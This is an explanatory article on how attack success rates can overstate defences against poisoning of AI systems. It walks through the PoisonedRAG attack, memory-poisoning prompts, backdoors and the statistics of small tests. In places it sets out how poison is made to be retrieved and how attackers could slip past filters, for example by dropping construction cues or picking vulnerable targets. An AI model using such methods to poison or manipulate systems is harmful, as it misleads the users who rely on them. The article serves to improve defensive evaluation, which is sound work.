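# How attack success rates can overstate defences against poisoning attacks

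## Poisoning attacks, and the argument from a low attack success rate

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tries to control what an AI system does by planting harmful material in something the system learns from or looks up. The attacker doesn't need to break into the system or change the user's question. Publishing a web page, editing an encyclopaedia article or sending an email that the system will later read can be enough. Researchers usually judge a defence against these attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in a test that produce the result the attacker wanted. Many papers report that a defence reduced the ASR from near 100% to near 0%. The strength of that evidence depends on which attacks the researchers ran, on what system, and how they scored the results.

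### Where poison enters

Poison can reach a system through its training data, through a document collection that it searches, or through its own stored memory.

Language models learn from huge volumes of text, much of it from the open internet, where anyone can publish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated how a malicious publisher could exploit this. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read) in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* includes a passage in which the researchers report that 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost five dollars to generate, raised harmful content by 4.8%.

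Poison in training data can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the classic example, a street-sign classifier that works normally except that it classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a special sticker is on it. Their attacker controlled the whole training process, as a firm that trains models for others would. An attacker can succeed with less control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in language models through documents in the training data.

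Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a document collection, the corpus, for the few passages most similar to the user's question, and the language model uses those passages to answer. An attacker who can add text to the corpus can therefore influence the answer without changing the model. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tried this on the open web and described it in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog eating on a personal website, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it to people who asked. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with her own article but failed, perhaps because several other pages had by then repeated Germain's claim.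 One success and one failure are too few to estimate how often such an attack works, so researchers run many attempts and count the successes.

Memory is the newer route for poisoning. Assistants and agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) now keep notes from one session to the next. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an attack succeeds only if the agent writes something to memory, the attacker controls what it writes, and a later session retrieves the entry and acts on it. The attacker needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary malicious instruction must be in the model's input each time it is to have an effect. Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting this for advertising. Over 60 days, its researchers identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links,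 that told AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. These 50 prompts were attempts, and how well they worked varied by assistant and over time.

### The parts of a test

Researchers measure a defence by staging an attack themselves. They start with a victim setup, which is the system under attack, including its model, training recipe, retriever, settings and existing data. They then choose targets, each a question, image or topic on which the attacker wants a particular wrong output. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", where the attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook". The poison set is the set of poisoned items the researchers use in the evaluation, and the poison budget is the number of poisoned items the attacker may insert, in total or per target.

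A defence is anything the operator adds to keep the poison from having its intended effect. For a RAG system it might be a filter on documents entering the corpus, a check on retrieved passages, or a way of combining evidence so that a few bad passages cannot decide the answer. For a classifier it might be a check of the trained model for signs of a backdoor.

The ASR has a slightly different definition for each kind of attack. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, give the usual one for a classifier with a backdoor:

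$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in D_{\text{nt}} \text{ with } f(T(x)) = y_t}{\text{number of } x \in D_{\text{nt}}}$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *T* adds the trigger to an input, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the label the attacker wants, and *D*<sub>nt</sub> is the set of test inputs that do not truly belong to that class. Including inputs from that class would inflate the ASR. Suppose a test has 1,000 street signs, of which 100 are speed limits. A sound classifier that ignored the sticker would correctly label those 100 as speed limits, so counting them would give it an ASR of 10% even though it has no backdoor. The researchers therefore put the sticker on only the other 900. If a classifier labels 855 of them as speed limits, its ASR is 95%.

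For a targeted attack on RAG, the unit is the question. With *n* targeted questions, the measure that Zou and colleagues use comes to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{LLM}(q_i,\, E(q_i,\, D \cup P)) = a_i\big)$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is a targeted question and *a<sub>i</sub>* the answer the attacker has chosen for it. *D* is the clean corpus, *P* is the poison set, and *E* stands for the handful of passages that the retriever fetches from the two together. The indicator **1** equals one when the system gives the attacker's answer and zero otherwise. An ASR of 97% on 100 questions means that 97 of them drew the attacker's answer. A wrong answer of some other kind does not count.

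Studies of memory poisoning have no such standard formula. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. They measured an average ASR of about 50% on two agents.

### PoisonedRAG, the usual test for retrieval systems

Most RAG defences are tested against the PoisonedRAG attack. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the corpus or query the system's language model. In the black-box version, which is the most relevant here, the attacker cannot inspect or query the retriever either. The attacker can only get a few passages into the corpus, whether by editing Wikipedia, by putting up fake news or a website, or as an insider with access to a company's own documents.

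For a planted passage to work, the retriever must rank it among the passages closest to the target question, and the language model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. When the researchers planted only the wording of the question, the retriever fetched it reliably, but the ASR on one dataset was 3%. On the same dataset, the ASR was 69% for passages written to mislead, with nothing added to attract the retriever, and 97% for the full attack.

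The preprint version, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), describes experiments on three standard question-answering datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, whose corpora hold about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The researchers made ten random draws of ten questions from each dataset, without repeats, for a total of 100 targets per dataset. All were closed questions with a specific factual answer, and GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer for each. The poison budget was five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the ASR was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across all eight language models in the black-box tests, the ASR ranged from 88% to 99%.

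The rates are this high partly because the retriever fetched five passages, the same number as the attacker planted for each question. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages the model read were poisoned. Other attacks work with fewer planted passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces *CorruptRAG*, which is limited to one per question.

PoisonedRAG quickly became a common benchmark. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tabulates 21 published evaluations of RAG defences. Of these, 18 used PoisonedRAG or poison modelled on it, and 11 used exactly 100 target questions per dataset, as the original experiments had. The attack is probably popular largely because it is convenient. Its code and texts are public, the black-box version needs little computing, and closed questions are quick to score. The attack also succeeds so often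 against undefended systems that a working defence can show a large effect. *PoisonedRAG* proposes the black-box method as a baseline for studies of more advanced attacks.

There is also a good scientific reason, since defences are hard to compare when every study picks its own questions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) make this complaint about earlier studies in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, so they used a shared set of 100 targeted questions for each category of attack and ran 13 attacks against 7 defences.

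### The two baselines

A low ASR with the defence on means little without the undefended baseline, which is the ASR of the same poison set, on the same targets and victim setup, with the defence off. The table shows why, using some of Zhang and colleagues' results on Natural Questions. Besides PoisonedRAG, it covers a prompt injection attack, which plants an instruction to give the attacker's answer, and Phantom, which is meant to make the system refuse any question containing a trigger phrase. The two defences are a filter on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and TrustRAG, which removes passages that cluster suspiciously and has the language model assess the rest.

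| Attack | Measure | No defence | Perplexity filter | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | ASR | 62% | 60% | 5% |
| | Correct answers | 27% | 27% | 68% |
| Prompt injection (black-box) | ASR | 94% | 94% | 3% |
| | Correct answers | 2% | 3% | 72% |
| Phantom | ASR | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| | Correct answers | 99% | 96% | 82% |

TrustRAG greatly reduced the ASR, from 62% to 5% for one attack and from 94% to 3% for the other. (PoisonedRAG's undefended ASR is lower here than in the original experiments, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to the choice of language model.) The perplexity filter had almost no effect on either attack. TrustRAG's 0% against Phantom isn't evidence that the defence worked, because Phantom had also failed against the undefended system.

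The clean baseline is how the victim setup behaves with no poison in it. It includes how often the system gives the attacker's chosen answer through ordinary error and how often it answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues selected questions on which their system never gave the attacker's answer without poison, so they could attribute those answers to the poison. Without an attack, the default system in *PoisonedRAG* answered 70% of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO, so even a perfect defence should not be expected to raise its accuracy to 100%.

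Accuracy also shows whether a defence stops the system from answering correctly. A system that refused every question would have an ASR of zero but would answer nothing correctly. In *TRIS* (2026), an evaluation of a three-layer filter for RAG, the undefended system's accuracy was 74–82% without poison and 13–33% under attack, with ASRs between 64% and 87%. The filter restored accuracy to within 2 points of the clean baseline on Natural Questions and 6 on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA the gap was 16 points, because one layer removed genuine evidence needed to answer the questions. In the Phantom row of the table, the attack was having no effect, yet correct answers fell from 99% to 82% under TrustRAG. The defence presumably caused most of that loss.

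### From a low rate to a neutralised threat

With both baselines in place, a paper can report a result such as the one that Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, obtained with the original PoisonedRAG passages, a fall in ASR from 79% to 1% on 100 target questions. It is tempting to go from there to a neutralisation claim, the claim that the defence removes the threat, which is a good deal stronger than saying that it lowered the ASR on one test. The step needs more premises than the two rates supply. In full, the argument runs as follows:

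1. Without the defence, the ASR is near 100%.
2. With the defence, the ASR is near 0%.
3. The targets in the test represent those an attacker would choose.
4. The poison in the test represents what an attacker would use.
5. The victim resembles the systems that people deploy.
6. The corpus resembles the ones those systems learn from or search.
7. The score records the harm that matters.
8. An attacker who knew the defence would do no better.

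Therefore, the defence neutralises the threat.

Premises 1 and 2 are observations, because the researchers ran the attack with the defence off and then on, and counted how often it succeeded. The other six premises are assumptions, and the two rates don't show whether they hold. For example, the ASR on a hundred factual questions could be 1% whether or not real attackers care about such questions.

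Premises 3 to 6 concern how closely the test resembles the world outside it. The companies that Microsoft identified wanted assistants to trust and recommend them, whereas Zou and colleagues chose closed factual questions at random. Relying on premise 3 means assuming that a defence that protects the factual questions would also protect the recommendations, which may be true but would need a separate experiment to establish. Premise 7 connects the count to the damage, since researchers score whether a particular answer appears, while an operator worries about users acting on bad information. Premise 8 concerns how attackers respond once the defence is in use. A test against an existing attack measures how well the defence handles poison made by people who had never seen that defence, but later attackers can study it and change what they write.

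The argument needs all of these premises. If one of the assumptions is false, the observations still support a smaller claim, that the defence lowered the ASR of this attack, on these targets, in this victim setup. That can be useful to know, because a filter that catches published poison will catch people who copy it. But an operator who plans to open a corpus to outside contributors and count on the defence to keep it safe is relying on the neutralisation claim.

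## How many targets are tested, and which ones

If an attack succeeds on one of 100 tested targets, researchers know the results for those 100, but the claim that a defence works also covers targets nobody tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate, much like a poll of how a country will vote. The ASR estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, which has a definite value only once someone has specified a threat model. The threat model states what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how common each is, and the conditions attackers work under, such as what they know and how many attempts they get.

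### Comparing a defended system with an undefended one

An ASR of 79% without a defence and an ASR of 1% with it are estimates of two probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing such estimates meaningfully. Conceptual coherence requires that it make sense to compare the two probabilities, and measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure the probability it estimates. They developed the argument for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it is meant to refuse, and they leave out attacks that need access to a model's weights or training. The reasoning also applies to poisoning because it depends on how researchers calculate a rate, whatever access the attacker has.

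Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks with ASRs of 89% and 31%. For the jailbreak with the lower rate, the researchers generated one response to each harmful request. For the other, they generated 392 responses per request, sampling eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. The two ASRs therefore measured different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which jailbreak is better.

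A test of a defence is coherent if the attacker has the same targets, poison budget, number of attempts and criterion of success with the defence on and off. Researchers who switch the defence on and off within one victim setup keep most of these the same automatically. Taking the baseline from another paper is riskier, because the setups may differ. The black-box PoisonedRAG attack had an ASR of 97% on Natural Questions in the original experiments but 62% in the setup that Zhang and colleagues used. Anyone who tested a defence in Zhang's setup but took the baseline from the original paper would overstate the defence's effect by 35 percentage points.

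Validity depends partly on the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether each attack succeeded. Suppose the true probability of success is α, the judge recognises a share *s* of real successes, and it mistakes a share *e* of failures for successes. Then the ASR that researchers should expect to see is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = s\,\alpha + e\,(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable (α = 50%) and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. A defence could create such a difference by changing how a system words its answers. An undefended system might answer "Tim Cook", while a defended one might mention that name among several conflicting reports, which is harder to score. When the true rate is near zero, *e* matters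 most, because if the judge counts 2% of failures as successes, even a perfect defence will appear to have an ASR of 2%.

The targets also have to match the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that it included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that only one of the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities clearly did. High ASRs on such requests are poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

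### What zero successes can rule out

Even with a perfect judge and randomly chosen targets, a small test leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose an attack has a true success rate *p* against a defended system and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

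$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes in the test | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 25 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 11.3% | 95% |
| 0 of 100 | 2.95% | 53% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.30% | 7% |

If none of *n* attempts succeeds, and *n* is about 30 or more, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible given the test, and the true rate may be far lower. If one of 100 attacks succeeds, as in the TriShieldRAG result, the upper bound is 4.7%.

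Many papers would report no uncertainty here, because the usual standard error for a proportion, the square root of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*, is zero when the observed rate *p̂* is 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this wrongly suggests certainty. They also simulated thousands of small evaluations. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on this standard error contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. With a uniform prior, the one-sided Bayesian bound for 0 of 100 is 2.9%, almost the same as the one in the table.

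The drop from 79% to 1% on 100 questions is far too large to be chance. But 100 questions are too few to show whether the remaining rate is 0.1% or 4%, and a claim that the defence neutralises the attack depends on that rate.

Small tests are also bad at ranking good defences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two systems question by question when they are tested on the same questions, because some questions are hard for every system and this shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose one defence lets through five attacks out of 100, and another lets through only two of those five. If the defences were equally good, all three differences would favour the same one a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that either is better. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful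 outputs from 1% to 0.5% between two models requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. Tests of RAG defences usually use only 100 questions per dataset.

### Attackers who try more than once

Even a residual attack success rate of 2.95% gives an attacker with 25 independent tries about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Tries can also be cheap, as with the batch of fake vaccine articles, which cost five dollars.

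How much a single success helps an attacker depends on the goal. An attacker who poisons an agent's memory may need only one successful write, but a company that wants assistants to recommend its product to everyone gains little if one answer happens to recommend it. Papers should therefore report how many tries their ASR allows and explain in the threat model why that number is realistic.

The calculation also assumes that tries are independent, which an average cannot confirm. Suppose a defence has an ASR of 3%. The attack might always succeed on three targets in every hundred and never on the other 97, so trying each target 25 times would still succeed on only 3% of them. Or it might have a 3% chance of success on every target, so 25 tries at each would succeed on 53% of them. A test that tries each target once gives the same 3% in both cases.

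Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. In another experiment, they repeated 160 plain requests up to 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier evaluation had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

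More recently, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar result in an ordinary setting. It generated 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests at a default temperature of 0.8, with no special attack prompt. On manual inspection, about 42% of the requests had succeeded at least once. These percentages are for jailbreaks and should not be used as estimates for poisoning. But a RAG system also generates its answers with some randomness, and if the poisoned passage stays in the corpus, each new user who asks the question gives the attacker another try with no extra effort.

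Researchers can remove the ambiguity by repeating each attempt and publishing the results for each target. Kaur uses the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2 model to show the information lost otherwise. The documentation reports four harmful outcomes among 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. From the published figures, readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

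### Targets that share poison

The bounds in the table assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. If researchers use one template to write the poison for ten questions, and a filter catches that template, all ten attacks will fail. Those ten failures may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent failures.

The standard correction is the design effect, which for groups of *m* attempts with a correlation of ρ within each group is

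$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For example, if 100 questions share poison in groups of ten, with a within-group correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is then about 18, and the upper bound on the success rate when no attempt succeeds rises from about 3% to about 15%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the formula for independent attempts is only a rough shortcut. It is better to model the dependence directly, for instance with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each group its own success rate. The bound in this example is then about 10%, which is lower than the shortcut's but still more than three times the bound for independent attempts.

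| Correlation within groups | Design effect | Effective sample | Bound by the shortcut | Bound by the beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 6% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 | 15% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

Researchers estimate the correlation by checking whether successes bunch together in some groups, so they can't estimate it from a run with no successes. From the defended run alone, zero successes in 100 attempts could match any row of the table, and the bound could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 26%. Researchers could estimate the correlation from the undefended run if it has both successes and failures, but the defence may change the correlation. For example, a filter that removes a whole template at once could well make outcomes within groups more alike. Where researchers can choose, the simplest remedy is to make the poison for each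 target separately, or at least to use many small groups.

Dependence of this kind is common in other evaluations. Miller calculated standard errors for three language-model tests in which groups of questions share a passage of text or are translations of one another. Adjusting for these groups made the standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large. Like the usual formula, though, Miller's has the flaw of giving a standard error of zero when every score is the same.

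Repeated training runs on the same target may not be independent tests of an attack. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made barely visible changes to a small fraction of an image classifier's training pictures so that the trained model would give one chosen picture the wrong label. They used ten randomly chosen cases in each experiment and trained eight new victim models per case. In one experiment, they reported a success rate of 100.00% with a standard error of 0.00. The 95% lower bound on the true rate would be 96% if the 80 runs were independent, but 74% if all eight runs of a case always came out the same way, because there would then be only ten independent observations.

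Evaluators must also decide what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts to a system and bases each on the previous response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. An independent repetition would start afresh with a different expert or random seed. Likewise, if an attacker revises one poisoned page a hundred times and every version fails, that is one failed campaign. It would be wrong to treat the revisions as a hundred independent trials and put an upper bound of 3% on the attack's success rate.

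### Rates near 0% and 100%

An ASR of 0% doesn't show how close the attacks came to succeeding. A filter might give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above 0.6. The ASR is 0% whether the poisoned passages in the test all score 0.95 or all score 0.61, but in the second case an attacker who made slightly less suspicious passages would get them all through.

An attack success rate (ASR) near 100% can also make a defence's effect hard to see. The PoisonedRAG attacker plants enough passages to fill all five places in the retriever's results, so the attack may still work after a defence removes some of them. A defence that always caught two of the five passages might barely reduce the ASR, but it could stop an attacker who could plant only two.

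So a test in which every case is easy for the defence cannot show where the defence begins to fail. More cases of the same kind help surprisingly little. Kaur measures the weight of a test without successes by comparing how likely that result would be against a bad system and against a good one:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

Here *q*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that one trial succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The further the ratio falls below one, the stronger the evidence that the system is acceptable.

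Suppose that easy attacks get past a weak defence 0.2% of the time and past a strong one 0.1% of the time. By the formula, a hundred failed attacks then shift the odds towards the strong defence by a factor of only 1.1. If harder attacks get past the weak defence half the time and past the strong one 5% of the time, ten failures shift the odds by a factor of about 600. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are hard to know in practice. Kaur recommends a positive control to confirm that the attack can expose a weak defence. For poisoning, this would be a system whose defence is known to be weak. Researchers could also raise the poison budget or strengthen the attack in steps until it starts to succeed, which would at least show where the defence fails.

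### How much targets differ

All these calculations apply only to targets chosen in the same way as those in the test. As Kaur notes, finding no failures on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate on another unless there is some reason to connect the two. This matters because research on image classifiers shows that some targets are easier to attack than others.

Before 2020, researchers studying this kind of poisoning often tested the same two pairs of classes. They poisoned dog pictures so that the model would label a bird as a dog, and frog pictures so that it would label an aeroplane as a frog. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) kept those pairs for their main experiments in *MetaPoison*, then compared them with every pairing of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures. They trained ten victim models per pairing, using a tenth of the usual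 data to save computation. The two traditional pairs were about average in difficulty. Trucks were the hardest class to get mislabelled, and frogs were the easiest.

Huang and colleagues also tested targets within a single pair of classes, using poisoned frog pictures to attack 20 aeroplane pictures and training victim models repeatedly for each. Success rates varied widely from one aeroplane picture to the next, and they concluded that success depends more on the particular target than on the pair of classes. This also affects how to read their main results, because each rests on 60 trained models but only ten target pictures, the first ten of the class in the test set.

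In the same year, Geiping and colleagues also warned that testing selected pairs risks misjudging the overall success rate, so they drew the class, the wrong label, the target and the pictures to be poisoned at random. They settled on ten cases as a compromise, because each case needs its own poison and a network trained from scratch, and they urged later researchers to draw new cases, ideally more of them. With so few cases, the uncertainty could be large. In one setting the average success rate was 32.5% with a standard error of 12 points, so a rate of 10% or 55% would not have been surprising.

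More recent experiments on CIFAR-10 measured the spread on a much larger scale, using the *Witches' Brew* attack. The researchers first trained several models on clean data and recorded how often, throughout training, the models labelled each test picture correctly. They call this share ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), and it can be calculated without running an attack. A picture that models learn early and keep getting right has a high EPA, while one whose predicted label keeps changing has a low EPA.

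From each of the ten classes, they took the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. For each picture, they tried all nine wrong labels as the attack's goal and trained eight models per label, for 72,000 attacks in total. For aeroplanes, the ASR was 47% on the high-EPA pictures and 94% on the low-EPA ones. Among individual cars, the ASR was 22% for one with an EPA of 0.999, 90% for one at 0.68, and 99% for one at 0.03. When the victim instead adapted an already trained model, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded on 50% of the hard targets and 95% of the easy ones.

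An attack's success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. Averaged over the same 100 aeroplanes, the ASR was 57% for the hardest label to induce and 74% for the easiest. EPA does not account for this, so the researchers added two measures that do. Poisoning distance is roughly how far a clean model's parameters must move, in the direction that favours the wrong label, before the model gives the target that label. The other measure is a lower bound on the share of poisoned training data that the attack would need. For one target and all nine wrong labels, the distances took 1.3 seconds to compute and the lower bounds about 30 seconds, while training a single victim model from scratch took up to an hour and 40 minutes.

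These experiments also show how rates near 100% can hide differences between targets. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the ASR on dog pictures was 96% for the hard targets and 99% for the easy ones. When only 0.1% was poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%.

The contrast between hard and easy targets comes partly from comparing extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between EPA and the ASR was only −0.14 for the *Witches' Brew* attack, and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, EPA did not reliably predict difficulty, and in one comparison the supposedly hard targets were easier to poison than the supposedly easy ones. The researchers suspect that their models had too few pictures of each class to learn properly. The evidence that targets differ in difficulty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that anyone can predict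 which ones are hard. It also comes almost entirely from image classifiers, so it does not show how much the questions put to a RAG system differ in the same way, though it would be surprising if they did not.

### Testing an attack and testing a defence

Which targets to test depends on the claim. Someone who says that an attack is powerful should show that it works on hard targets, because success on easy ones is unremarkable. Someone who says that a defence is effective should show that it protects the targets that are most vulnerable with the defence in place, because an attacker would do best to choose those.

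An average ASR over random targets can hide weaknesses in both attacks and defences. Easy targets raise an attack's average even if it usually fails on others, and a large number of safe targets can keep a defence's average low even if a few are badly exposed. Suppose that under some defence 5% of questions remain vulnerable and an attack on them works 60% of the time, while the other 95% are completely safe. The average ASR is 3%, but an attacker who can identify the vulnerable questions has an ASR of 60%. If only 1% of questions are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them 37% of the time.

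Attackers choose their targets. Thomas Germain made up a ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog eating, a topic on which there was presumably little else to retrieve. A random sample from a standard question-answering dataset would rarely include a question like that. A company promoting its own product has less freedom because it can't switch to a more convenient product, but it can still choose among the many questions for which its product might be the answer.

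Hand-picking easy targets makes an attack look stronger than it is, but it makes the test of a defence more demanding. Hand-picking hard targets makes the defence look better than it is, because many of those attacks would have failed anyway. Readers can detect this if the researchers also report the success rate without the defence on the same targets. That baseline can't show whether the defence has changed which targets are vulnerable. For example, a defence that takes a majority vote among retrieved passages might protect popular subjects well but leave obscure ones, with only one or two genuine passages, as exposed as before. Researchers who test only the targets that were easiest to attack without the defence could miss those obscure subjects.

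Keeping only the targets on which an attack worked against the undefended system can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose the attack's success rates on different targets are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The attack will work on half of them in a single run. If the researchers keep that half and run the same attack again with no defence, it will succeed only 67% of the time, because some of the first successes were luck. A useless defence would appear to have cut the ASR from 100% to 67%. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the undefended baseline again, in new runs, after choosing the targets.

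Looking for the worst target after the test can instead make a defence seem weaker than it is. Suppose a defence holds the ASR to 3% on each of 100 targets, and researchers attack each target eight times. About nine times out of ten, at least one target will show two or more successes, for an apparent ASR of 25% or higher, even though no target is weaker than the others. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of runs to find the weak targets and another to measure them, or by ranking targets in advance with a measure like EPA that doesn't depend on the attack's results. For a RAG system, the ranking might use how often the language model answers a question correctly without retrieval, or how many genuine passages support the right answer. Researchers would first have to check that such a measure predicts which attacks succeed when the defence is on.

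## How the test poison was made

After choosing their targets, researchers write poison for them, and how they write it can largely determine a filter's score. Suppose every poisoned passage in a test opened with the same odd phrase. A filter that looked for the phrase would catch them all, and its results would look the same as those of a filter that could recognise misinformation. But an attacker could get past it by leaving the phrase out. The phrase would be a construction cue, a feature that test poison has because of how it was made and that an attacker could drop and still succeed.

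The poisoned passages in PoisonedRAG have a cue of this kind. In the black-box version, Zou and colleagues got the passages retrieved by copying the target question to the start of each one. For example, a passage meant to produce the answer "Tim Cook" starts with "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", followed by made-up evidence. Few genuine documents contain a user's question word for word, so a filter can catch the poison without assessing its claims. Kumar and Sahaym investigated how much this cue affects published results.

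### Two measures of a poison set

Kumar and Sahaym use two numbers to describe a poison set. Anyone with the poisoned passages, the target questions and the clean corpus can calculate both before running a defence.

Containment is the share of poisoned passages that contain their target question word for word. The comparison ignores capitalisation, punctuation and extra spaces, so a copied question still counts if its question mark is missing.

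Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose length is ordinary for the corpus. If ℓ<sub>5</sub> and ℓ<sub>95</sub> are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the word counts of the clean documents, and *P* is the poison set, then

$$\text{length overlap} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in P \text{ with } \ell_5 \le \text{words}(x) \le \ell_{95}}{\text{number of } x \in P}$$

When the overlap is zero, a filter could catch all the poison by counting words and would wrongly flag only about one in ten clean documents.

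| Corpus | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (Natural Questions) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial reports | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal contracts | 1.00 | 0.00 |

These figures are for PoisonedRAG passages in the four corpora that Kumar and Sahaym used. For Natural Questions, they used the poisoned text that Zou and colleagues had released, and for the other corpora they generated new poison from the attack's published template. Most of the poisoned passages for Natural Questions have between 33 and 43 words, which is unremarkable because clean passages in that corpus commonly have between 8 and 195. The medical poison is about as long, but it stands out because medical abstracts are much longer. The legal figure reflects the corpus more than the attack, because the researchers had cut the contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words,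 which makes any other length unusual.

They also built two deliberately crude detectors to test how well each cue could identify poison on its own. One scores a passage only by its length. On the medical corpus, it caught every poisoned passage and flagged no clean ones. The other looks for the target question in the passage and breaks ties by the share of the question's words that appear there. On Natural Questions, it caught every poisoned passage and flagged 2.5% of the clean ones. Neither detector checks whether a passage is true. If a published filter does no better than these two on the same poison, its results are not evidence that it does anything more sophisticated, though it may.

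### What published evaluations used

To find out how common such cues are, Kumar and Sahaym checked the papers, code and released data behind the 21 evaluations in their survey.

| Poison in the evaluation | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
| Uses some other construction without the question | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from what the researchers published | 6 |

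The eight are therefore a minimum. Most of the five evaluations with a substitute cue used poison that repeats one misleading fragment, sometimes as many as ten times. In the data for the D-SCAN detector, Kumar and Sahaym found that poisoned passages typically had 119 to 162 words while every clean passage had exactly 100, so word count alone could separate them almost perfectly.

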